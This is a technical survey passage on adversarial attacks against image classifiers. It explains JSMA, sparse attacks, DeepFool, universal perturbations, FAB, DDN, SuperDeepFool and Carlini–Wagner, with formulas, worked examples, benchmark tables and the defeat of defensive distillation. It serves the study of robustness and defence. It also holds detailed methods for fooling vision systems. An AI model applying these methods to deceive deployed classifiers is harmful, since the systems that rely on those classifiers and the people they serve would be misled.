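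Images of 0, 2 and 8 were the hardest to turn into other digits, and images of 1, 7 and 9 were the easiest. As targets, 1 and 7 were hard to reach, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy. Papernot and colleagues found that difficult pairs needed more changes to leave the original class, and that the remaining distance to the target was about the same for all pairs. They connect this with the network's higher confidence in some digits, but confidence in the original digit cannot explain why the same image is harder to turn into a 1 than into an 8. A likely reason is that this version of JSMA can only add white, so it can draw the extra strokes that turn a 1 into an 8 but cannot erase the loops of an 8 to leave a 1.

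To compare pairs of digits, Papernot and colleagues defined the hardness of turning source s into target t as

H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ,

where ε is the average share of pixels changed at a success rate τ. They ran the attack with nine different limits, from 0.3 to 38.3 per cent of the pixels, and approximated the integral from the results. If success rates of 0, 50 and 100 per cent went with average changes of 1, 3 and 5 per cent, the hardness would be 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 per cent. The definition breaks down for a pair on which the attack never succeeds. The integral is then zero, and the pair would rank as the easiest of all. This matters little on MNIST, where almost every attempt succeeds eventually.

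Calculating hardness takes thousands of attacks, so they also proposed a quicker way to predict it, called adversarial distance. This is 1 minus the share of pixels with nonzero saliency at the first step. If 196 of the 784 pixels have nonzero saliency, the distance is 0.75, and values closer to 1 should mean a harder target. Distances averaged over 1,000 images varied across digit pairs in a similar pattern to hardness. Papernot and colleagues also suggested using the smallest distance over many images and targets to measure a network's robustness. Gradient masking would make that measure unreliable, because a network whose gradients are all zero would get a perfect score of 1 however many adversarial examples it had.

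Adding 18,000 adversarial examples to the training set as a defence reduced the success rate of new attacks by 7.2 per cent and raised the average number of changed pixels by 37.5 per cent.

### Readable is not the same as imperceptible

Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to check whether humans still read the altered digits as the originals. Each participant saw three images and said whether each was a digit and, if so, which one.

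The 74 participants who saw unaltered images read 95.3 per cent of them correctly. Another 184 saw 1,707 images with varying numbers of whitened pixels. Below a distortion of 14.29 per cent of the pixels, they read 90 per cent correctly, and above it only 71 per cent. That threshold is 112 of 784 pixels, exactly the most that the 56 steps of the main experiment could change. A third group of 203 saw images in which the size of θ varied. Changes of up to 0.7 per pixel made almost no difference to reading, while fully white or fully black pixels lowered the share of correct answers to about 90 per cent. (The groups add up to 461, so some people apparently took part more than once.)

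These results support the claim that most of the altered digits are still readable. People misread about 5 per cent more of the altered images than of the unaltered ones, so the 97.10 per cent includes a small share of images that confuse people too.

The paper also concludes that people cannot perceive the perturbation, but no one asked the study's participants whether an image looked tampered with, and 32 white dots around a digit on a black background are easy to see. This matters if someone inspects the images. For example, a clerk could notice the speckles around a 3 that a postal machine had misread and pull the letter out.

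Software can also detect them, even when an attack changes few pixels. Papernot and colleagues found that the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher in their altered digits than in the originals, though they did not expect this test to work reliably elsewhere. *USAD* (2026), a statistical method for detecting attacks, had a detection power of 1.000 against a recent sparse attack that changed between 10 and 100 pixels.

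### Too many pairs and too many pixels

An MNIST image has 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 pairs of pixels, which a computer can score quickly. A colour image of 299×299 pixels has about 3.6 × 10¹⁰ pairs of values, more than 100,000 times as many, and JSMA has to score them again at every step. Carlini and Wagner found that this required too much computation on ImageNet. Scoring single pixels would have been feasible, but the success rate then fell sharply, so they recorded JSMA as failing on every ImageNet image. This 0 per cent success rate reflects the computation the search needs. ImageNet networks are still vulnerable to sparse changes, since Carlini and Wagner's own ℓ0 attack reached random target classes on every image, changing 410 pixels on average.

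JSMA also changes more pixels than necessary. For random targets on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's version of JSMA changed an average of 56 pixels with logits and 45 with probabilities, while their own attack changed 16. On CIFAR-10, JSMA averaged 58 with logits and 110 with probabilities, and their attack averaged 13. JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds two at a time, and a pixel that has turned white stays white even if later changes make it unnecessary. Carlini and Wagner's attack instead starts with every pixel and discards those that contribute least.

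A deeper weakness is that JSMA uses a slope to predict the effect of a jump across the whole range from black to white. A slope is accurate only for small steps, and a sparse attack takes larger steps to change fewer pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested such predictions on recent networks, using the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit and falls below zero when an attack succeeds. On nine adversarially robust CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between the predicted and actual change in the margin from adding a pixel was between 0.10 and 0.28. On five ImageNet networks it was between −0.21 and 0.04, which is no better than guessing.

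### Maximal JSMA

JSMA requires the attacker to pick a target class and decide in advance whether to brighten or darken pixels. Wiyatno and Xu removed both choices. Their non-targeted variant lowers the score of the correct class until another class scores higher. Maximal JSMA considers every class and both directions at each step, then changes the pair of pixels with the highest saliency score. It also records past changes so that a pixel does not flip back and forth.

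Maximal JSMA fooled Wiyatno and Xu's network on every MNIST image the network had classified correctly, changing 14.9 pixels on average, and on 99.9 per cent of such images from CIFAR-10, changing 17.4 values on average. In a separate test with slightly different networks, it needed fewer changes than the original JSMA on MNIST (14.1 pixels against 17.9) but more on CIFAR-10 (19.1 against 15.5). This comparison favours the original JSMA because they ran it towards every target and kept the fastest result. The main advantage of Maximal JSMA is that it needs only one run.

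With steps of 0.1 and a maximum change of 0.5 per pixel, Maximal JSMA changed 31.5 pixels on MNIST instead of 14.9, but the ℓ2 length of the perturbation fell from 3.04 to 1.71. An attacker who wants the digit to look clean may prefer to make fainter changes to more pixels.

Wiyatno and Xu disagree with Carlini and Wagner about whether JSMA can defeat defensive distillation, a training method that makes the logits so large that the gradients of the probabilities round to zero. Both papers report that JSMA fails on such networks when it uses the probabilities. Carlini and Wagner report that it also fails with the logits, which they attribute to the equal weight it gives to irrelevant classes. In Wiyatno and Xu's tests, JSMA succeeded on all MNIST images when it used the logits to choose which pixels to brighten, compared with 0.1 per cent when it used the probabilities. They note the contradiction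 but do not explain it. If their result is right, the defence only masked the gradients used by the probability-based version of the attack.

### Sparse attacks since JSMA

SparseFool, a 2018 attack, avoids scoring pairs of pixels by approximating the decision boundary as flat and looking for a sparse way across it. According to *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), it needed 2.9 times fewer changes than JSMA on MNIST and was 4.7 times faster. On ImageNet it changed 0.21 per cent of the pixels on average, which would be about 105 pixels in a 224×224 image, and took about 7 seconds per image. The appendix to *SparseFool* (2018) describes the noise as imperceptible or negligible when very few pixels change, but possibly quite perceptible when more do.

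A flat approximation can be badly wrong on networks trained to resist attacks. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) reports that SparseFool changed a median of 469 and 463 of the 784 values in an image on two adversarially trained MNIST networks. On one robust CIFAR-10 network, the median was 3,072, every value in the image.

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses random search instead of gradients and needs only the model's scores. The attack swaps some of the changed pixels for randomly chosen ones, gives the new pixels random extreme colours, and keeps the result only if the loss improves. Croce and colleagues report that it outperformed all earlier ℓ0 attacks, including white-box ones.

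A calculation in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* explains how blind guessing can work so well. Suppose 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful, and the attacker may change 20 pixels and needs at least 10 of them to be helpful. A random set of 20 succeeds at most about once in 70 million tries. Swapping one pixel at a time and keeping every improvement takes about 300 steps on average. The calculation assumes that each helpful pixel contributes the same amount regardless of the others, and the measured effects of swaps were close to additive.

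Cinà and colleagues returned to gradients with σ-zero. The number of changed values gives no useful gradient, because it stays the same when a changed value grows or shrinks. They replaced this count with a smooth sum in which a change δᵢ contributes δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001. A change of 0.5 contributes 0.996, and a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09. Gradient descent on this sum and the loss together leaves many tiny changes, so the attack resets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold rises while the image fools the network and falls when it does not.

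σ-zero needed to change a median of 16 and 9 values on the two MNIST networks, 11 to 32 on four robust CIFAR-10 networks, and 5 on an ordinary ImageNet network. The median was only 3 on one robust ImageNet network, but that network was not necessarily weaker, because images that a network misclassifies without any attack count as zero changes, which lowers the median for less accurate networks. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies a smoothed ℓ0 norm to whole pixels and groups of pixels as well as to single values.

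The strongest results of 2026 come from attacks that combine gradients with random search. GRS, the attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, uses gradients to choose which pixels to try and in which direction to change their colours. It then runs the network on the altered image and keeps the change only if the margin falls. It can also drop pixels it added earlier. When GRS accepted every change without checking the margin, as JSMA does, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 17.5 per cent robust accuracy when up to five pixels could be changed, compared with 6.0 per cent with the check.

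They compared GRS with sparse-AutoAttack, which runs Sparse-RS and two versions of a gradient attack and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Some of the results are below, given as robust accuracy in per cent, so lower means a stronger attack.

| Network | Pixels allowed | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 5 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
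| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, robust to ℓ∞ changes (Wang) | 20 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on sparse attacks (sTRADES) | 20 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 50 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, robust to ℓ∞ changes (XCiT) | 50 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

GRS beat sparse-AutoAttack or came within one percentage point of it in 17 of the 18 main settings, using less than half of the ensemble's maximum computation. It was much stronger than σ-zero on robust CIFAR-10 networks, where σ-zero left 19 to 37 per cent of images correctly classified with a budget of 20 pixels. Cinà and colleagues, however, found σ-zero stronger than Sparse-RS and the same gradient attack in 17 of 18 comparisons. Their budgets counted colour values instead of pixels, and they gave each attack 1,000 steps (2,000 for Sparse-RS) instead of 10,000. The ranking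 of sparse attacks depends considerably on how researchers count changes and how long they let the search run.

The table also shows that training against small changes to every pixel gives little protection against large changes to a few. The Wang network kept 3.1 per cent accuracy when 20 of its 1,024 pixels could change, while the network trained on sparse attacks kept 58.0 per cent. Even 58.0 per cent is too high, because GRS and sparse-AutoAttack each find adversarial examples that the other misses. Counting an image as broken if either attack succeeds lowers the figure to 56.3 per cent.

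## DeepFool: finding the nearest decision boundary

DeepFool is an untargeted white-box attack that looks for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes an image's label. Like JSMA, it uses gradients, but to estimate the distance to the nearest decision boundary, and it moves the image only that far. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced the attack to measure how robust large networks are. L-BFGS was too slow for that, and FGSM gave only a rough estimate of the smallest perturbation.

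### A single straight boundary

A linear classifier with two classes chooses between them by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, so its decision boundary is a line in two dimensions and a flat surface in more. The shortest way to a flat surface is perpendicular to it, and w points in that direction. A step of length d straight towards the boundary changes f by d × ‖w‖₂, so the distance is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂ and the smallest perturbation is

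r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂².

For f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the value at the point (3, 4) is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20, and the weight vector w = (3, 4) has length 5. The perturbation is −20/25 × (3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), which has length 4. It moves the point to (0.6, 0.8), where f is zero. No shorter step can reach f = 0, because a step of length d lowers f by at most 5d.

### Many boundaries

With more classes, the current class c has a boundary with each of the others. The distance to the boundary with class k depends on how far k's score is behind and how quickly a step can close the gap:

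distance to k = |f_k(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖∇f_k(x) − ∇f_c(x)‖₂.

DeepFool computes this ratio for every other class and moves the image toward the boundary with the smallest one. The nearest boundary need not belong to the class with the second-highest score. Suppose a network labels a picture "cat", with "dog" 1 point behind and "fox" 2 points behind. If the gradient difference has length 1 for "dog" and 4 for "fox", the distances are 1 and 0.5, so "fox" is closer.

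### Repeating the estimate

These formulas are exact for a linear classifier. A deep network's boundaries are curved, so DeepFool approximates them as flat near the current image, takes the step that would reach the nearest one, and recomputes the scores and gradients at the new point. It repeats this until the label changes, and the perturbation is the sum of all the steps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that fewer than three steps were usually enough.

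With two classes, DeepFool is a version of Newton's method for finding where a function is zero. For example, if f(x) = x² − 4 and the starting point is x = 3, the boundary is at x = 2, a distance of 1 away. The value at x = 3 is 5 and the slope is 6, so the first step leads to 3 − 5/6 ≈ 2.167. The second leads to about 2.006, and later steps approach 2 without crossing it. DeepFool therefore multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02. After two steps, this turns a change of −0.994 into −1.013, just enough to cross the boundary.

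The method also works with other norms. For ℓ∞, the ratio uses the sum of the absolute gradient differences in place of their Euclidean length, and every pixel moves by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient difference. In the linear example, both coordinates fall by 20/7 ≈ 2.86. This is smaller than the largest change in the ℓ2 solution, 3.2, but the ℓ2 length rises from 4 to 4.04. FGSM would move in the same direction here, but the attacker would have to choose the step size.

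Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call DeepFool greedy and do not guarantee that it finds the smallest perturbation. Each step takes the shortest way to the boundary from the current point, with no correction back towards the original image. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, later proved that the two-class version reaches the boundary if the boundary is close enough and the gradient neither becomes too small nor changes too quickly. The proof does not show that DeepFool reaches the nearest point on the boundary.

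The attacker also cannot choose the new label, since DeepFool picks the nearest class at each step and can switch between steps. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016), a guide to a collection of standard attack programs, therefore lists it as untargeted only. The library's version lets the user limit how many classes DeepFool considers, which saves time on ImageNet, where a full search needs the gradients of 1,000 scores at every step.

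DeepFool changes the network's predicted label whether or not it is correct. If the network has already misclassified the image, crossing the nearest boundary may correct the mistake, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes.

### Comparison with FGSM and L-BFGS

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested all three attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, but only DeepFool and FGSM on two ImageNet networks. They divided the ℓ2 length of each perturbation by that of the image and averaged the results over the test set. The table gives this relative perturbation, with the time per image in brackets.

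| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | not tested |
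| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | not tested |

The ImageNet times come from a graphics card and the others from a laptop without one. DeepFool found slightly smaller perturbations than L-BFGS and was more than 30 times faster. On GoogLeNet, its perturbations were about 25 times smaller than those of FGSM. They were on average about 500 times smaller than the image for GoogLeNet and 370 times smaller for CaffeNet, although the paper says that a perturbation 1,000 times smaller is enough to fool these networks.

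The comparison with FGSM favours DeepFool. FGSM changes every pixel because it works within an ℓ∞ limit, and changing pixels that hardly matter raises its ℓ2 score. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used a single ε for each dataset, the smallest that fooled 90 per cent of the images, whereas DeepFool adapts to each image. If ten images need changes of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, an attack that fits each image averages 5.5, but a single size that fools nine of them has to be 9.

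A second comparison removes the mismatch of norms by using the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool and measuring both attacks in ℓ∞. On the four smaller networks, FGSM's perturbations were 1.9 to 3 times as large as DeepFool's, compared with 3.5 to 5.2 times in ℓ2. Some of the remaining gap must come from FGSM's single ε.

### Fine-tuning on DeepFool's examples

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then trained the four smaller networks for five more passes through the training data, using only perturbed images. With DeepFool's images, the average relative perturbation needed to fool the network rose by 50 per cent on MNIST and by about 40 per cent for Network in Network on CIFAR-10. With FGSM's images, it sometimes fell. Training on DeepFool's images lowered test error on clean images from 1 to 0.8 per cent for LeNet on MNIST and from 11.5 to 11.2 per cent for Network in Network. Training on FGSM's images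 raised it to 4.4 per cent for LeNet and 21.2 per cent for Network in Network.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that FGSM's perturbations were too large for training. To test this, they doubled and tripled DeepFool's perturbations before training, and the networks became less robust as the perturbations grew. On MNIST, a large enough perturbation can turn a 1 into a 7, so the network learns from images with wrong labels. Goodfellow and colleagues found that FGSM images improved accuracy on MNIST, but they kept clean images in the training loss, so the two results do not contradict each other.

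A network's measured robustness also depended on the attack used to test it. After Network in Network was trained further on FGSM images at a lower learning rate, measurements with FGSM overstated the gain in robustness and did not show an initial drop that appeared in measurements with DeepFool.

DeepFool can also overestimate robustness, which casts doubt on the gains of 40 and 50 per cent, since they were measured with DeepFool alone. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, tested it on an adversarially trained MNIST network. DeepFool's median perturbation had a length of 5.29, compared with 1.90 for their own attack. With perturbations limited to a length of 1.5, the network's accuracy was 93.1 per cent against DeepFool alone, but 67.3 per cent against the best of three attacks for each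 image.

### One perturbation for most images

DeepFool computes a new perturbation for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, used it to build a single perturbation v that changes the labels of most images. The algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images:

1. Add v to the next image. If the label changes, move on.
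2. If it does not, run DeepFool on the altered image to find the smallest extra change that flips the label, and add this change to v.
3. If v now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest perturbation within the budget. For ℓ∞, this means cutting off every value at the limit.
4. Repeat until v fools the desired share of the training images.

A correction for one image can undo the effect on an earlier one, so the algorithm makes several passes.

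Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed v from 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class, and tested it on the 50,000 validation images. With an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale, it changed the labels of 93.7 per cent of the validation images on VGG-F, 84.0 per cent on ResNet-152, 78.9 per cent on GoogLeNet and 77.8 per cent on VGG-19. With an ℓ2 budget of 2,000, about 4 per cent of an average image's norm, the rates on six networks ranged from 82.0 to 90.3 per cent. These fooling rates differ from error rates because they count every changed label, including those of images the network had already misclassified.

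A universal perturbation is much larger than an individual one. Its size relative to the image is 4 per cent, about 20 times DeepFool's average on GoogLeNet. But the attacker can apply it to new images without further computation, and doesn't need many images to create it. On GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than the number of classes, fooled the network on more than 30 per cent of validation images. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, reports a fooling rate of about 50 per cent for 2,000 images. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) proposes a method that needs no images from the data.

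The perturbations also fooled networks other than the one used to compute them, on between 39.2 and 74.0 per cent of images. The perturbation for VGG-19 fooled each of the five other networks on more than 53 per cent of images.

One direction can work for many images because the decision boundaries near them have related orientations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the smallest perturbation for each of many images, which is perpendicular to the decision boundary near that image. Most of these perturbations lay close to a space with far fewer dimensions than the image. If the boundaries had unrelated orientations, the perturbations would point in unrelated directions, and no single v could do much better than random noise. A random perturbation of length 2,000 within a 100-dimensional space of this kind fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38 per cent of new images, compared with 10 per cent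 for one drawn from all directions. The algorithm's own perturbation reached about 85 per cent at this length, so the shared space explains only part of its success, and the rest comes from choosing a good direction within that space.

On GoogLeNet, perturbed images from many different classes mostly ended up with one of a few dominant labels out of the 1,000 possible, although the algorithm does not aim for any particular label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the image space.

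The same network has many universal perturbations. Processing the training images in a different order gave perturbations that looked alike but were almost perpendicular to one another. This may help explain why training against them had limited success. After VGG-F was trained for five more passes on images with perturbations from a pool of ten, a newly computed perturbation still fooled it on 76.2 per cent of images, down from 93.7 per cent. After a second round with a new pool, the rate was 80.0 per cent.

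### Attacks that find smaller perturbations

The smallest ℓ2 perturbation ends on the decision boundary and is perpendicular to it there. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues checked DeepFool's perturbations for both properties on CIFAR-10 networks. When they shortened the perturbations for a ResNet-18, the fooling rate fell sharply only at about 90 per cent of the original length, so many perturbations had overshot the boundary. To check direction, they measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the perpendicular, which would ideally be 1. It was 0.89 on the small LeNet but only 0.14 on ResNet-18, an angle of about 82 degrees.

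Three later attacks address these faults in different ways. Rony and colleagues' DDN ("decoupled direction and norm") follows the gradient of the loss to choose a direction, then rescales the perturbation to a set length instead of estimating the distance to the boundary. If the image already fools the network, the length shrinks by 5 per cent for the next step; otherwise it grows by 5 per cent. The search therefore keeps crossing the boundary while it looks for a better direction.

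FAB, which Croce and Hein (2019) introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, is closer to DeepFool. It also treats the nearest boundary as flat at each step, but it projects both the current image and the original onto it. The next image is a weighted average of the two projections, with a small overshoot. The original's projection gets at most 10 per cent of the weight on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which is enough to keep the search from drifting away from the original. When the label changes, FAB saves the result, moves 10 per cent of the way back to the original and continues from there. At the end, it searches the line between the original and the best result for a closer adversarial point. It can also repeat the whole search from random starting points.

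FAB also handles the limits on pixel values more carefully than DeepFool, which ignores them when it computes a step and then clips any values outside the range. Take f(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 at (0.2, 0.9), with both coordinates limited to [0, 1]. DeepFool's step leads to (−0.1, 0.6), which is clipped to (0, 0.6), where f is still 0.1. FAB computes the nearest point on the boundary within the allowed range, which is (0, 0.5).

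Multiplying all the network's scores by a constant doesn't change FAB's steps, because the score gap and its gradient scale by the same factor. This protects FAB against one kind of gradient masking. On a CIFAR-10 network with very large scores, robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 was 90.2 per cent under an attack that followed the gradient of the loss and 0.3 per cent under FAB.

SuperDeepFool adds one correction to DeepFool. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, then keeps only the part of the perturbation perpendicular to the boundary at that point. For example, if the perturbation is (0.3, 0.4) and the perpendicular direction is (0, 1), the attack keeps (0, 0.4), which reduces the length from 0.5 to 0.4. If the shortened perturbation no longer changes the label, the attack runs DeepFool again from there. On ResNet-18, the correction raised the cosine of the angle between the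 perturbation and the perpendicular direction from 0.14 to 0.72.

The table compares the ℓ2 lengths of DeepFool's perturbations with those of the later attacks, for pixel values between 0 and 1. The lengths are medians, except in the FAB rows, where they are means.

| Network | DeepFool | Later attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.29 | 1.43 (DDN) |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.150 | 0.132 (DDN) |
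| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 0.266 | 0.319 (DDN) |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 1.13 | 1.00 (FAB) |
| MNIST, adversarial training in ℓ∞ | 4.95 | 1.12 (FAB) |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.28 | 0.21 (FAB) |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training in ℓ2 | 0.91 | 0.70 (FAB) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.31 | 0.09 (SuperDeepFool) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, adversarial training | 1.36 | 0.80 (SuperDeepFool) |

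On most of these networks, the later attacks found perturbations 10 to 40 per cent smaller than DeepFool's. The gap was much larger on the ordinary ResNet-50 and on one adversarially trained MNIST network, where DeepFool overestimated the distance to the decision boundary more than fourfold. In Rony and colleagues' MNIST test, DeepFool failed on 24.6 per cent of images, and they counted each failure as a very large perturbation, which raises DeepFool's median.

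DeepFool found smaller perturbations than DDN on Inception v3, but DDN rounded its images to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file at every step. At this image size, a perturbation of 0.266 changes a typical pixel value by only about an eighth of a level, so rounding may account for some of the difference. On ResNet-50, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found smaller perturbations with DDN, with a median of 0.17 compared with 0.31 for DeepFool.

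The improvements differ greatly in how much computation they need. SuperDeepFool computed an average of 37 gradients per image on the ordinary ResNet-50, compared with 23 for DeepFool. FAB found perturbations almost as short as SuperDeepFool's, with a median of 0.10, but used 900 gradients. These figures come from the papers that introduced the attacks. *AttackBench* (2024), which compared more than 100 attack implementations under the same query limit, reports that very few outperform the rest.

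A faster attack also makes it practical to train on near-minimal perturbations. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on SuperDeepFool's examples and tested it with other attacks as well, which the original DeepFool experiments had not done. The median length of the perturbations FAB needed to fool this network was 1.03, compared with 0.75 for the network Rony and colleagues trained on DDN's examples. The difference may not be due entirely to the better attack, because the training perturbations could be up to 2.6 long for the first network and only 1 for the second.

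## Carlini–Wagner and PGD: attack by optimisation

DeepFool cannot target a chosen class, and it can badly overestimate the distance to the boundary on networks trained to resist attacks. The two white-box attacks that became standard, Carlini–Wagner and projected gradient descent (PGD), use the gradient of a loss to improve a perturbation step by step. Carlini–Wagner searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label, while PGD limits the perturbation's size and maximises the classifier's loss within that limit.

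### A penalty that stops at the boundary

Like the L-BFGS attack, the ℓ2 version of the attack by Carlini and Wagner adds the size of the perturbation to a penalty for not reaching the target class, and minimises the sum:

‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ).

Carlini and Wagner replace the training loss, which L-BFGS used as its penalty, with the gap between logits, f = max(highest other logit − target logit, 0). If the target "dog" has a logit of 2 and the highest other logit is 5, for "cat", then f is 3. It falls to 0 when the "dog" logit reaches the highest other logit, and stays at 0 if the "dog" logit rises further.

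In the earlier linear example, the score is −1, the weight vector has length 5 and the boundary is 0.2 away. For a step of length d towards the boundary, the objective is d² + c·max(1 − 5d, 0). With c = 0.04, it is smallest at d = 0.1, which falls short of the boundary. For every c from 0.08 upwards, it is smallest at exactly d = 0.2, because the penalty reaches zero at the boundary and a longer step only increases d². L-BFGS could overshoot to 0.48 because the training loss keeps falling beyond the boundary.

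On a deep network c matters more. If it is large, gradient descent moves towards the target without keeping the perturbation short. Carlini and Wagner therefore use 20 rounds of binary search to find the smallest c that works. (In L-BFGS the constant multiplies the size of the perturbation instead, so the attacker wants the largest that works.) On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with longer perturbations.

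Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties on 1,000 MNIST attacks. With random targets, attacks using the training loss needed perturbations about 25 per cent longer than those using the logit gap, and attacks using three penalties based on probabilities failed about half the time. To explain this, they examined the network's outputs along a straight line from an image to its adversarial version. The logits change almost linearly, while the target's probability stays close to zero and then rises sharply. For one penalty, the gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the adversarial one. A constant large enough to start the search is therefore about half a million times too large by the time the search reaches the adversarial image.

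Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them inside the objective can trap the search: if a pixel has drifted to 1.3 and counts as 1, a small change to the 1.3 has no effect, so the gradient is zero. Carlini and Wagner avoid this with a change of variable,

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1),

and search over w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid pixel. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5, w = 1 gives 0.88 and w = 3 gives 0.998. The trick mattered less than the penalty, however. With the logit gap, simply clipping the image after each step gave perturbations of about the same length.

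The ℓ0 version, already compared with JSMA, runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly to decide which pixels to discard. The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so gradient descent shrinks that change while the second largest grows, and can go back and forth between them. The ℓ∞ attack instead penalises every change above a threshold, lowers the threshold by 10 per cent whenever all changes fall below it, and stops when they no longer do.

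The table gives the average size of successful perturbations, with the success rate in brackets where it is below 100 per cent. The ℓ2 rows use the easiest target, to match DeepFool, and the ℓ∞ rows use a random target.

| Attack | Norm | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | ℓ2 | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| DeepFool | ℓ2 | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Carlini–Wagner | ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
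| Iterative gradient sign | ℓ∞ | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |
| FGSM | ℓ∞ | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

In ℓ∞, most of the improvement over FGSM comes from taking many steps instead of one. Iterative gradient sign, which repeats FGSM with small steps, found perturbations almost as small as those from Carlini and Wagner's attack and was about ten times faster. Its perturbations were slightly smaller for the easiest CIFAR-10 targets, although Carlini and Wagner claim that their attacks are never worse than earlier ones.

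Another claim is that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of one brightness level out of 255, is enough to give an ImageNet picture any label. The average change is about 1 level for the easiest target, 1.5 for a random one and 2.5 for the least likely, so the claim holds only for easy targets. Changes of two or three levels are still very hard to see.

### The test against defensive distillation

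Carlini and Wagner used the attack to test defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) had proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. The defence changes the softmax by dividing every logit by a temperature T. At T = 100, logits of 2, 1 and 0.1 give probabilities of 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330 instead of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The procedure has four steps:

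1. Train a network at a high temperature.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image.
3. Train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, with these probabilities as labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 when the second network is in use.

A badly written 7 might get the label "0.6 for 7, 0.4 for 1". Papernot and colleagues expected such labels to prevent overconfidence and make the network less sensitive to small changes. They tested the defence with JSMA on 100 images per dataset, with nine targets per image, changing at most 112 values in each. At T = 100, JSMA's success rate fell from 95.89 to 0.45 per cent on MNIST and from 87.89 to 5.11 per cent on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points, and the gradients shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016)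 reported that the defence also worked against FGSM.

Their analysis shows that a higher temperature shrinks the gradients if the logits stay the same, but training at T = 100 makes the logits about 100 times larger, which offsets the higher temperature. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. When the temperature is set back to 1, a gap between two logits that would have been 5 is now 500, so the class with the lower logit gets a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so both the probability and the gradient round to zero.

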